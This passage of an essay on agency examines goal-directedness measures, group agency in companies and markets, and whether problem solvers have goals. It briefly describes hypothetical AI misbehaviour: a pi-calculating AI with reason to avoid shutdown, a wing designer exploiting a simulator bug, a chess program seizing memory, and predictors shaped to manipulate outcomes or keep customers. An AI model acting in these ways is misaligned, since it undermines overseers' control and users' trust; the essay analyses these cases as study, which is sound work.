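| 1,000 independent thermostats in one day | 1,440,000 | 2 | 998,000 |

This is the wrong kind of support for the claim about span, because the score adds up evidence from separate decisions, whereas the repaired claim requires a system's parts to work together. A thermostat can outscore a chess program by making the same easy decision all day. The 1,000 thermostats can score 1,000 times as much as one, although none of them responds when another fails.

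Greater span on the other measures doesn't raise the score either. Multiplying the value of every outcome by the same number leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse pursuing something a thousand times more important would score the same. If today's choices can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, goals about next week score no higher than goals about tomorrow. The only firm requirement is that a system must have some influence over an outcome, since otherwise its score for that outcome is zero.

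The formula does not include the amount of computation inside the system, so Block's machine would score the same as a person who gave the same replies. The score does depend on how unlikely the system would be to achieve the goal by chance. MacDermott and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that had to reach the far side of a small grid while the wind blew it towards a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the target was one square, 21.4 when it was two, and between 16 and 19 when it was three or four. A narrow target can still be easy to compute. Someone who knows a four-digit code can enter it without thought, but a stranger would have one chance in 10,000 of guessing it.

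The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that doesn't behave randomly gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. A system may also look aimless because nobody has measured the outcome it is aiming at. The score applies only to the situations in which the researcher measured it. A chess program that has the goal of winning and one that has a set of habits that happen to win could score the same in ordinary games. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system's circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish the two.

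### Self-awareness and the tests

None of the four tests measures self-awareness. Kenton and colleagues say the mouse must be "aware" that the ice has changed, but it can learn this fact about the ice from repeated attempts. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes their definition as functional rather than phenomenal, so the definition doesn't require consciousness either. Kenton and colleagues point out that Ngo has a much stronger kind of agency in mind, and his list includes self-awareness and scale.

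A system's self-awareness could affect its behaviour and therefore its score. For example, the hospital robot that didn't know it was Unit 7 did not act on the message sent to Unit 7. A test might show that the robot wasn't pursuing the goal of following instructions, but wouldn't show that it had failed to recognise itself.

McGregor and colleagues also mention that their framework can't distinguish between beliefs that describe the same state of the world. For example, it treats the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits as the same as the belief that it holds a number of biscuits whose square is 49, though a person can hold the first without the second. It therefore can't distinguish Larry's thought "I will get a haircut" from a belief that is merely about Larry, if both would send him to the barber's. Baker's argument that forming an intention requires the thought "I" depends on this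 distinction, so a high score on any of these tests would not answer that argument.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making some choices, which together they call a reference frame. They adapt Barandiaran's definition and require an agent to have a boundary, to be the source of its own actions, to have a goal, and to adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a choice:

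- *Boundary*: a person feeling the way with a stick may or may not include the stick.
- *Source of action*: whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the researcher puts in it, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
- *Goal*: a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so observers need some principle for ruling out meaningless goals.
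- *Adaptation*: a program that always responds to the same situation in the same way adapts if a new response to a new situation counts, but not if only a new rule counts.

Owen's patient shows how much such choices can matter. If observers record only her movements, she influences nothing they measure, so MEG gives her a score of zero. If they include the brain scans, her score can be positive, because she can affect the scans by choosing to imagine either tennis or her home.

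Abel and colleagues say that their argument has neither a precise definition of a reference frame nor a proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but this doesn't follow from different frames giving different answers. Speed is relative to a frame too, but people who choose the same frame will agree about how fast a train is going, and some frames are much more useful than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. This would bring their view close to Dennett's, because how well a frame predicts behaviour is objective.

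*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) rejects frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. The view does have that consequence, but the consequence is not a reason to think the view false. The paper also objects to judging agency by behaviour alone, since the best poker player can lose with bad cards and a brain can form intentions that its body cannot carry out.

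Kagan and colleagues instead divide systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems respond to their current input and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but process information by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to this class is not enough. This condition concerns the kind of computation, not the amount. AlphaGo's policy network fails it once training has ended, however many operations it performs, while a very simple system could meet it if its own activity changed its rule.

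The classes are meant to describe systems as they are in themselves, but a thermostat's class depends on what we count as its internal state. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats", which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. McCarthy's thermostat helps to explain why. It does nothing while the room is within a degree of the set temperature, so within that range the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room last reached. If we count the switch's position as part of the thermostat's internal state, the thermostat has a memory and belongs in Class II, but if we count the position as another input, the thermostat has no memory and belongs in Class I.

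## Companies and states as agents

Whether a thermostat has a memory depends on what we count as part of it. The same question is harder for a company, because most of its parts are people with beliefs and desires of their own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) against the view that talk about what a company wants is only a loose way of talking about what its directors and staff want.

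List and Pettit define agents in general and then ask whether any groups fit the definition. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) explains that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to change things on the basis of both. A state is a belief or a desire because of its function, whatever it consists of.

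A bicycle company might have a sales forecast for Poland, a target of 50,000 sales, and the staff and money to pursue it. If it builds more bicycles when the forecast rises and stops advertising once it reaches the target, the forecast functions as a belief and the target as a desire. The people who happen to be shopping in a supermarket share no such beliefs or desires. Two people carrying a piano downstairs act together, but their individual intentions explain everything they do, so List sees no need to attribute further intentions to the pair. Pettit (2023) also counts political states, which govern societies and represent them abroad, as group agents.

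List allows that a thermostat may meet the definition in a very basic sense, though he thinks we gain little by describing it as an agent. The definition requires neither self-awareness nor phenomenal consciousness.

### Three directors and a factory

A company could meet List's definition by adopting whatever most of its directors believe. But this can leave it with inconsistent beliefs even if each director's own beliefs are consistent.

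Suppose the bicycle company's three directors agree that it should open a factory in Poland if demand will be high (P) and it can hire enough skilled staff (Q), but not otherwise.

| Director | P: demand will be high | Q: the company can hire enough staff | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board believes whatever most of its members believe, it believes that demand will be high, that the company can hire enough staff, and that these two things are not both true. Nobody can act on all three beliefs together. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts. Most judges may agree that there was a contract, and most may agree that the defendant broke the contract if there was one, but most may still find for the defendant.

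A cleverer way of counting votes would not help. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure for issues connected in this way can do all of the following:

- work for every combination of consistent views that the members might hold;
- give a consistent set of verdicts that accepts either each proposition or its negation;
- give every member equal weight;
- settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' views on that proposition.

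The case of the three directors shows why. Two of them accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. A procedure that treats all members and all propositions alike must therefore give these three propositions the same verdict. It cannot accept all three, because they are inconsistent. Rejecting all three is also inconsistent, because the board then denies P and denies Q but holds that both are true.

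### How a group stays consistent

A group has to give up one of the four requirements, and it usually gives up the last. The board could vote only on demand and staff, and infer from those votes whether to open the factory. It would then open the factory, although two of the three directors think it should not. Or it could vote only on whether to open the factory and decide against it, but it would then have no view about demand or staff to guide its next decision.

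With three conditions instead of two, voting on each condition separately can commit a board to a conclusion that every director rejects. If each of three directors doubts a different condition, every condition still passes by two votes to one, so the board concludes that all three hold. According to *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Pettit argues that certain groups come under great pressure to be consistent as groups, even if that means accepting conclusions that all their members reject. A company that told its bank that demand would be high and told its suppliers the opposite would soon have trouble with both.

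Boards also settle questions one at a time and treat earlier decisions as binding, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. If the directors accept P in January and Q in February, they have to open the factory in March. If they vote on the factory in January, they reject it. They then accept P in February and have to deny Q in March, although most of them think the company can hire enough staff.

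List and Pettit describe a more flexible procedure. The members take a provisional vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against what the group has already decided. If the views conflict, the members choose which to give up, and it need not be the latest one. This requires the group to keep a record of its views and respond to contradictions in it.

How much self-awareness this involves depends on how the group does the checking. If a secretary applies a rule for spotting conflicts to a list of past decisions, the check is something like the hospital robot's response to a low battery. If the directors ask whether the company was right to believe in January that demand would be high, they are considering one of its beliefs on its behalf, which is much closer to having beliefs about one's own beliefs. A board that votes only on P and Q doesn't need such a discussion to be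 consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that a group reflects on its views.

Moen objects in *Redundant Group Agency* that members often have an incentive to vote against what they believe. Ben thinks demand will be high but cares more about keeping the factory closed. If the board votes on P and Q separately, he can get his way by voting against P. The board then officially believes that demand will be low, which only Chloe believes. If demand is high, the board has a false belief that most of its members do not share. Anyone who predicted the board's view from the evidence available to it would have been wrong, but someone who knew what Ben wanted could have predicted it correctly. Moen concludes that treating such a group as an agent does not help us predict its behaviour.

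This is a good reason not to assume that a group believes what its evidence supports. But the belief still helps predict what the company does next. Once the forecast is official, the purchasing department will order less steel because of it, whatever Ben privately thinks. People's desires distort their beliefs too, and we still explain their actions by their beliefs.

### Ludwig's analysis

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig accepts that people can correctly say that a company intends something, but he thinks such statements are really about individuals and their roles. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), he starts from the idea of a *status function*, which something can perform only because people accept that it has that function, as they do with a banknote. Ludwig calls an institutional role, such as finance director, a *status role* because the person in it, unlike a banknote,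 performs the function partly by acting intentionally in the role, for example by making decisions.

On this kind of analysis, "the company intends to open a factory" means roughly that people with the authority to commit the company have adopted the plan, and that people in other roles intend to do their parts because of it. The company can keep its plan when all its directors retire, because others take over their roles. The analysis can also explain the voting example. "The board believes demand will be high" means that the directors have adopted this as a basis for the company's decisions. A director can do so in her role while privately doubting it, just as a lawyer can present a case that she finds unconvincing.

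List offers an argument for taking group agents more literally:

1. Our best theories of some social phenomena, such as how firms behave in markets, attribute beliefs and desires to groups.
2. We should accept, at least provisionally, that what our best theories refer to exists.
3. Therefore, we should accept, at least provisionally, that some groups are agents.

Ludwig can question how we should read the theories in premise 1. Economists also write about the average family with 1.9 children without implying that such a family exists. If we can restate every useful claim about a firm as a claim about people in roles, the theories are no evidence that the firm is an agent in addition to those people.

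List and Pettit think that a group's mind depends on its members, and List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. But they claim that we often explain more by citing what the group believes than by listing what each member believes. Each of the three directors can hold any of four combinations of views on P and Q, so there are 64 possible boards. If they vote on P and Q separately, 16 of these boards open the factory, and on 6 of those 16 most directors are against it. A competitor who wants to predict what the company will do next needs to know that it believes demand will be high, but gains little from knowing which of the 16 boards it has. Nozick's Martians missed this kind of pattern when they predicted every movement of the stockbroker's fingers.

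The reply shows that the group-level description is useful, and often the best one available, but it doesn't rule out explaining the same events through individuals, since the votes and the voting rule fully determine what the board decides. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, questions List and Pettit's realism here because he takes it to depend on the claim that we cannot explain what a group does through its individual members. Someone who accepts Dennett's test can still call the company an agent because the pattern is real, while anyone who thinks belief requires more than a predictive pattern will side with Ludwig.

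### Markets

A market affects more people than any company in it, but it has no board to decide what it does. Suppose frost destroys much of Brazil's coffee. The price rises, growers in Vietnam pick beans they would have left on the trees, and people in Oslo drink more tea. None of them needs to know about the frost. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point in 1945, using tin as his example.

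By the repaired claim about span of control, the coffee market looks like an agent. It brings supply and demand together after frosts, strikes and changes of fashion, and when some growers fail, others make up part of the loss. In *Self-organization and Self-governance*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael gives a reason to deny that it is one. She treats a free market, like a termite colony, as purely *self-organising*. Its parts jointly produce a signal about the whole, such as a chemical trail or a price, and each part responds to it locally. A *self-governing* system collects the information, combines it with what it has stored, and plans how to reach its goals. A ship's crew does this with a map, and a company does it through its head office.

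The two kinds of system differ in how they respond when the same event recurs. A ship that passes a lighthouse may turn left on the way out and right on the way home, because its response depends on where it has been and where it is going. Ismael says that a self-organising system, once it has settled down, responds to the same conditions in much the same way each time. A company is like the ship in this respect. When the price of steel falls, it may buy more, or it may buy none because it plans to make its frames out of carbon.

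Outsiders also have to influence a company and a market in different ways. If legislators want Walmart to stop selling bullets, they can order its head office to arrange it rather than visit every shop. A market has no head office, so to reduce bullet sales everywhere, the legislators would have to change conditions for all the buyers and sellers, perhaps with a tax.

Ismael concludes, against Dennett, that intentional descriptions apply literally to self-governing systems but only in an *as if* sense to self-organising ones. She adds that self-governance is at best a precursor of the richer intentionality that people have through language and culture.

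Markets are a harder case than termites, because traders make plans. The price of coffee can rise when someone forecasts a frost, and the same news may have a different effect after a crash. So the market as a whole is less short-sighted and less regular than Ismael's description suggests. She could answer that the foresight belongs to the traders and that no part of the market combines their forecasts into a plan for coffee. The futures price does combine them into a number, but it doesn't represent a goal for the market or compare ways to achieve one.

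Dennett could still say that the market "wants" to balance supply and demand, since this predicts what happens after a frost. But this description gives roughly the same prediction every time, and adding beliefs doesn't improve the prediction. Choosing the wrong desire also leads to mistakes. Someone who thinks the market wants to feed people will be surprised when food leaves a hungry region because people elsewhere can pay more for it. So a market is at most a very simple agent with one goal, despite its enormous effects.

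### Beer's maxim

The British management consultant Stafford Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he described waiting for a spare part for his car while the manufacturer moved parts between repair shops. From the company's point of view, the system's purpose was perhaps to limit the money tied up in stock, but from Beer's it was to not supply spare parts. He also concluded that the purpose of the railways was to discourage him from travelling by train. He knew that such conclusions could be absurd, and thought they illustrated how observers attribute purposes to systems.

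The maxim gives people a reason not to trust mission statements. Beer thought there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. If a company says safety comes first, but its accident rate rises for ten years without any change in how it works, its managers' good intentions are not guiding its behaviour.

Taken literally, though, the maxim makes every regular effect a purpose. Fire brigades regularly flood basements, but that isn't their purpose. The maxim also can't account for incompetence. A weak chess program loses every game against a grandmaster, yet its moves make sense only as attempts to win, and it would play quite differently if it were trying to lose.

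A better way to identify a company's aims is to change the circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse on the ice. Suppose someone offers the car manufacturer a way to deliver parts sooner without holding more stock. If the company refuses because delays persuade customers to buy new cars, the delays were an aim and not just a side effect of saving money.

### How well organisations solve problems

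Companies and states might seem the clearest real cases of wide control without much problem-solving ability. They run factories and armies, but a committee can take a month to make a minor decision.

In some respects, though, organisations solve problems far better than their members do. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that voting can make a group more reliable than anyone in it. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority will be right 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such people, the figure is about 98 per cent. This works only if their mistakes are independent. If they have all read the same misleading report, extra voters add little.

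Division of labour matters more in practice. In 2015 two teams of physicists published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in a paper with 5,154 authors. No single person could have built the detectors, run them and analysed the results.

Organisations do worse when a problem is hard to divide. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played chess over the internet against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, choosing each move by vote. Several strong young players recommended moves to them. Each side had a day per move, whereas a cheap chess program can now play better than those voters in seconds. The voters held out for 62 moves, much longer than most of them could have managed alone, and Kasparov found the game very hard.

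Organisations can also pursue incompatible goals. For years the European Union paid farmers to grow tobacco while funding campaigns against smoking. It is hard to say what the Union as a whole wanted people to do about tobacco. An observer could predict more by attributing one goal to its farming officials and another to its health officials.

"Limited problem-solving ability" describes a company's central leadership better than the whole company. A board that settles ten questions at each monthly meeting makes 120 decisions a year, some of which change what thousands of people do. But those decisions work only because engineers, accountants and computers solve many smaller problems in carrying them out. If we count all that work as the company's own, companies have a wide span of control and also do a lot of computation, so they are poor evidence about which of the two makes a system look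 intentional.

### Accounts and audits

Companies regularly describe themselves. A cash balance lets a company monitor its own state, and a report that compares its sales with those of its rivals represents it as one firm among others. If a regulator announces that an unnamed factory is polluting a river, and the company works out that the factory is its own, the company has learned something it would express using "we". An internal audit goes further by checking some of the company's beliefs, as when auditors count the bicycles in a warehouse to see whether the stock records are right.

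Ludwig could say that these are only cases of accountants and auditors thinking about the company. A report published for investors is also weak evidence of how a company sees itself. Before the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it published accounts that hid large debts, some of which its executives knew about. Better evidence would come from internal records that change what the company does, such as a forecast of low cash that makes it delay building a factory.

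List is willing to attribute awareness to groups. We can ask what the FBI is aware of in an investigation, meaning what information it holds, can retrieve and can report. An organisation may turn its attention to a scandal. List says his university has something like sleep when it closes for the holidays and responds only to emergencies. He also sees no obstacle to a group having thoughts about its own thoughts. But all of this concerns what a group can do with information, and he thinks it leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be the group.

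### Consciousness

Most people who accept that companies have intentions doubt that they have feelings, and Knobe and Prinz's experiments found the same contrast in how people talk. List looks for a principle that would justify this contrast. He rejects the idea that consciousness depends on having thoughts about one's own thoughts, because it would probably exclude dogs. Another theory ties consciousness to a "global workspace", which collects information from specialised processes and makes it available to all of them, and a well-run company could have one. List objects that the theory may explain how a system gains access to information but not why it experiences anything.

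He finds more promise in the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it processes information as a whole in a way its parts could not if separated. When systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious on this theory, and a company overlaps with the brains of its staff. Speech carries about 39 bits a second by one estimate, while some 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. If the brains are much more integrated than the company, the people are conscious and the company isn't.

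List presents this argument as tentative because the theory is controversial. The argument also depends on how people now communicate, and it does not show that a conscious group is impossible. But it would support what List and Pettit had argued in their book, that a company can have duties without mattering morally for its own sake in the way its employees do.

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reached a very different conclusion in "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015). Materialists think that everything, including the mind, is physical. They normally accept that rabbits are conscious, and Schwitzgebel argues that they shouldn't deny consciousness to intelligent aliens merely for having unusual bodies. He imagines squid-like creatures whose thinking takes place partly in limbs that can detach and signal to one another with light. If such creatures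 can be conscious, a conscious system's parts don't have to touch. The United States also has parts that exchange vast amounts of information, and it responds to threats, pursues goals and represents itself. Schwitzgebel argues that any materialist standard for consciousness that includes both the rabbits and the aliens will probably include the United States.

In *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Schwitzgebel compares his view with Pettit's. Pettit also accepts a form of group consciousness, but hopes for one that is philosophically interesting without being very mysterious. Schwitzgebel uses the term to mean a stream of experience, which most people find hard to believe a country has.

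A materialist could avoid Schwitzgebel's conclusion by adopting Tononi's rule that only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. But the rule has the strange consequence that if communication between Americans ever made the country more integrated than their brains, they would all stop being conscious, even if nothing inside their heads had changed.

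## Problem solvers without goals or preferences

Companies pursue goals through the work of people who have their own goals. No part of a theorem prover wants anything, yet one proved the Robbins conjecture. Whether that prover had a goal depends on which of three things we mean by "goal".

Suppose someone asks a theorem prover to show that there is no largest prime number. A correct answer is a list of lines that ends with this statement, where each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. This condition is the *task objective*. It is part of the problem, and anyone can use it to check the answer, even someone who hopes no proof exists.

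A *goal pursued in the world* is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about, as a driver acts to reach Leeds. A *preference* is a standing disposition to choose one state of the world over another across different situations. If the driver prefers living near her sister to living alone, that preference will, long after the trip to Leeds, affect where she looks for work and which flat she rents.

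A student in an exam may be solving a problem, pursuing a goal and acting on a preference. She tries to find the right answer in order to pass, and she wants to pass because she would rather be a doctor than anything else. But even people can solve a problem without preferring the result. An accountant can work out the lowest tax that a client may legally pay while thinking that the client ought to pay more.

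### Changing what a proof causes

We can test whether the prover pursues anything in the world by changing what its answers cause, much as Kenton and colleagues changed the ice under their mouse. Suppose an engineer connects the prover's output to the power supply, so that a proof shuts the computer down for good, and then rewires it so that a proof releases money for a faster computer. Given the same statement and settings, the prover prints the same proof both times, whereas a student who knew that the right answer would get her expelled would hand in a different one.

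This comparison is slightly unfair, because the student knows what her answer will cause and the prover lacks that information. If she didn't know that her answer would set off a fire alarm, she would write it down, even though she has plenty of goals. So the engineer should give the prover the equivalent information, perhaps by adding a statement about the power supply to its axioms. The prover might then derive that printing a proof will switch the computer off. But it would print that proof too, because nothing in the program compares a future in which the computer is on with one in which it is off.

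### The General Problem Solver

In *Intentions and Goals*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defines having a goal in a way that some theorem provers would satisfy. His definition requires three traits. *Aim* means that a system has a description of some future situation and can recognise how the present one differs from it. *Resourcefulness* means it has methods for reducing those differences, and *persistence* means it keeps applying them. Minsky thought that no machine had clearly shown all three until 1957, when Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver.

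At each step, the program listed the differences between what it had and the target, picked the most serious, and applied a technique for reducing differences of that kind. If this made things worse, it went back and tried something else. Suppose it has to turn the formula "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so it swaps them. The first half now contains "if" where it should contain "or", so the program applies a rule that turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q". It then swaps P and Q, finds no remaining differences, and stops.

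Minsky proposed that having an active goal simply means running a process like this. He applied the same analysis to a baby, who sweats and stretches out when too hot and shivers and curls up when too cold.

The baby and the program resemble each other, but the baby's present situation is a fact about the world. If someone opens a window, her body will respond to the cold. The program's present situation is a formula that only the program changes, and the program would produce the same final formula whatever effects that formula had. Minsky explains what pursuing something is, but his definition doesn't distinguish pursuing a formula from pursuing warmth.

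The General Problem Solver was also rather bad at solving problems. Minsky notes that it could not plan several steps ahead, so it could not accept a temporary setback for a larger gain. A program can therefore have Minsky's three traits without much problem-solving ability.

### Wanting something in the real world

In an online debate about the risks of AI, one side argued that solving a defined problem is separate from what they called "real-world intentionality". A parent has this intentionality because she wants her children to be safe and would not settle for a false belief that they are. A program that designs aircraft wings by trying millions of shapes in a fluid simulator lacks it, because the program searches for the shape with the best simulated performance. It would need a model of the world outside the simulator, and some way of connecting its symbols to real wings, to pursue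 a better wing in the world. This side thought that goals about the real world are extremely difficult to define for a machine that builds its own model of the world, so programmers would not create them by accident.

Suppose a bug in the simulator lets air pass through any surface less than a millimetre thick. The program may well find this flaw and recommend a wing as thin as paper. An engineer who wanted a real aircraft to fly would reject the design, because she uses the simulation to learn how a real wing would behave. The program has no reason to look beyond the simulation, because the design meets its task objective.

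It is harder to say what the parent has that the program lacks, because she too can act only on her own picture of where her children are. One participant doubted that people have real-world intentionality, and another replied that a definition of agency is of little use if people don't meet it. A more modest requirement would be that the system treats its picture of the world as possibly wrong. When a baby monitor goes quiet, for example, the parent may go and check, and she doesn't try to make her child safe by switching the monitor off. A machine with several sensors that check one another could partly meet this requirement, so real-world intentionality need not be all or nothing.

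The opposing side replied that a system has a limited kind of intentionality as soon as it selects actions by their predicted results. A chess engine does this when it considers possible moves, predicts the replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best score. On this view, an engine with more kinds of action and a model of more of the world could use the same procedure to choose which email to send or what to buy, and it would need nothing else to have real-world intentionality.

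*Chess bots do not have goals* gives reasons to doubt that a chess engine is trying to win in any wider sense. The engine doesn't protest or cheat in return when its opponent makes an illegal move, and it doesn't look for more games to win. Many different goals would produce the same legal moves, and only a few of them would look like a desire to win in other situations. In the discussion that followed, a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of AI, answered that chess programs are safe because they have few possible outputs, not because they lack goals.

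Both could be right about chess engines, which pursue a goal within the game but have no preference about anything outside it.

The reply is also right that wider goals require nothing mysterious, but more computation alone won't widen a system's goals. A stronger chess engine looks further ahead on the same board. For it to have wider goals, someone would normally have to give it other actions and a model of more than the board.

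Another participant in the wider debate imagined an exception. A chess program might learn to examine so many positions that the computer runs out of memory and closes other programs. This would free memory for the chess program and improve its play, so training would reinforce the habit, even though the program had no information about other programs. The example is speculative, and a simple memory limit would prevent the problem, but it describes how training could make a program's behaviour depend on effects unrelated to its stated task.

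### Almost any goal, or none

Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis* and allows for some exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

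Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi forever. He argues that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival. The pi calculator would have reason to stay switched on, because it could then calculate more digits. A program that returns the millionth digit when someone asks for it has no such reason, even if it uses the same method.

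The thesis does not settle whether the second program is possible at much higher levels of intelligence. Bostrom pictures a graph of possible agents, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. A system without a final goal has no place on the graph, so the thesis does not rule it out. *non superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal* distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, that some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips, from a strong version, that such an agent need not be more complicated or inefficient than the goal requires. Both versions are about which agents could exist, so neither implies that every intelligent system has a goal.

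Bostrom comes closest to describing a solver without goals when he imagines a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires, but he still supposes that it is motivated to pursue a final goal. His definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end is more helpful to those who think a solver could lack goals. The accountant example shows that someone can use this skill for an end she does not share.

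### Planning for someone else

Making tea requires a desire for tea, the ability to act, knowledge of where the kettle is, and a plan. These four parts of agency can belong to different people or machines. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which comes from what the patient wanted. A planning adviser supplies only the plan. People are also good at planning for goals they don't have. For example, homeowners plan how they would break into their own house so that they can fit better locks.

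Human advisers have goals of their own, which can distort their advice, and a planning machine might have them too. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues hope to avoid this with a design called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the range of possible actions. *The Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the design, proposes to increase intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances. One component generates ideas, and a neutral estimator assesses them. Users would ask how likely something is to be true and receive a probability.

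The proposal responds to a worry about current training methods. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that systems that learn to imitate people or to achieve particular outcomes can become goal-directed without their designers intending it. Part of Bengio's remedy, described in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, is to mark verified facts in the training data differently from what people have merely claimed. Users could then ask what is true and not just what a person would say.

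Another part of the remedy is *consequence-invariant* training, which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out. Developers must never select a predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose a company sells access to several versions of a theorem prover and keeps the ones whose customers renew most often. A version that tends to leave small gaps in its proofs might survive because customers come back to fill them. Its answers would then depend on their effects, although nobody had programmed it to keep customers. Developers also must not choose among versions by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, because a forecast can influence the event it describes.

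A forecast can influence the outcome it predicts, which creates a difficulty even for an honest predictor. Suppose a bank's customers read a forecast of whether the bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, they leave their money where it is, and the chance of failure is 10 per cent. Otherwise, they rush to withdraw it, and the chance is 90 per cent. Both "10 per cent" and "90 per cent" would be accurate once published, so the predictor can't choose between them on accuracy alone. A system that chose the forecast with the better result would be using it to influence what happens to the bank. The system could instead forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast, but a traffic forecast made this way will be wrong if drivers read it and stay at home.

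Training might also produce an agent by accident. Bengio argues that this is unlikely because agents make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. Their rarity alone is weak reassurance, since training does not pick predictors at random. Animals are also a tiny share of the possible arrangements of molecules, yet natural selection produced them. The argument also requires that consequence-invariant training does not favour agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that a fully trained predictor would be honest, and separately considers whether training could produce dangerous predictors before it is complete.

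### Does hard problem solving need agency?

In the University of Michigan working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated 2026), Chai and Railton argue that agency is central to how systems become intelligent. They describe agency in terms of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, assigning expected values to actions, making decisions, planning, learning from results, and doing all this with some independence. They think intelligence and agency evolved together in animals because acting on an expectation tests whether it is right. They also point to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human guidance.

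AlphaZero is good evidence that acting helps a system learn, but not that the system must keep acting once it has learned. A trained network can suggest a move in a single position without playing the rest of the game.

AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a harder case for Chai and Railton's view. They note that people don't usually regard it as an agent, because it only makes predictions. Yet the problem it solved was hard enough that two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Chai and Railton could reply that AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had found through decades of experiments. It did, but the agency in those experiments was the scientists', and AlphaFold needed none of its own.

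Their argument is stronger when a system needs information that does not exist yet. A household robot that keeps a kitchen stocked has to open the cupboards to see what is missing, and change its plan if the shop has run out of rice. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* adds that a system that switched targets at every obstacle would not reliably reach its original one. The world is also too unpredictable for anyone to write a complete plan in advance.

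However, the stable goal need not be inside the part that solves the problems. Each time a driver misses a turning, her satellite navigator can find a new route to Leeds. They keep heading there only because the driver entered that destination and has not changed it. Long tasks seem to require something that holds a goal steady, but this can be a person or a line of text that a program reads before each step.

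### Goals that fit any behaviour

Another argument that capable systems will have goals is based on consistent choice. Suppose someone will always pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, a pear for a plum, and a plum for an apple. After three swaps, she has her apple back and is three pence poorer. An agent can avoid such losses by choosing as if it were maximizing the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. Some people conclude that any sufficiently capable system will have a utility function and therefore a goal.

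The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that this tells us nothing about goals, because some utility function fits any behaviour at all. One of his examples is a robot that just twitches. We can describe a complete history of the world and give it a number by this rule:

utility = 1 if the robot twitches at every moment in that history, and 0 otherwise

The robot now maximises utility. The same trick works for the woman with the fruit, if we give a higher number to histories in which she makes more swaps. It also works for the theorem prover, if we give 1 to histories in which it prints what its program specifies. In each case, we had to know the behaviour before we could write the utility function, just as Dennett had to know that his lectern would stay put.

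A utility function is more informative if it is simple and continues to predict what a system does in new circumstances. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. An observer might think it wants to rid the world of blue objects, but that simple goal fails to predict what it does in unfamiliar situations. When a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot keeps firing at the hologram and ignores the projector. If someone covers its camera with a lens that inverts colours, it doesn't resist, and then it shoots at yellow objects.

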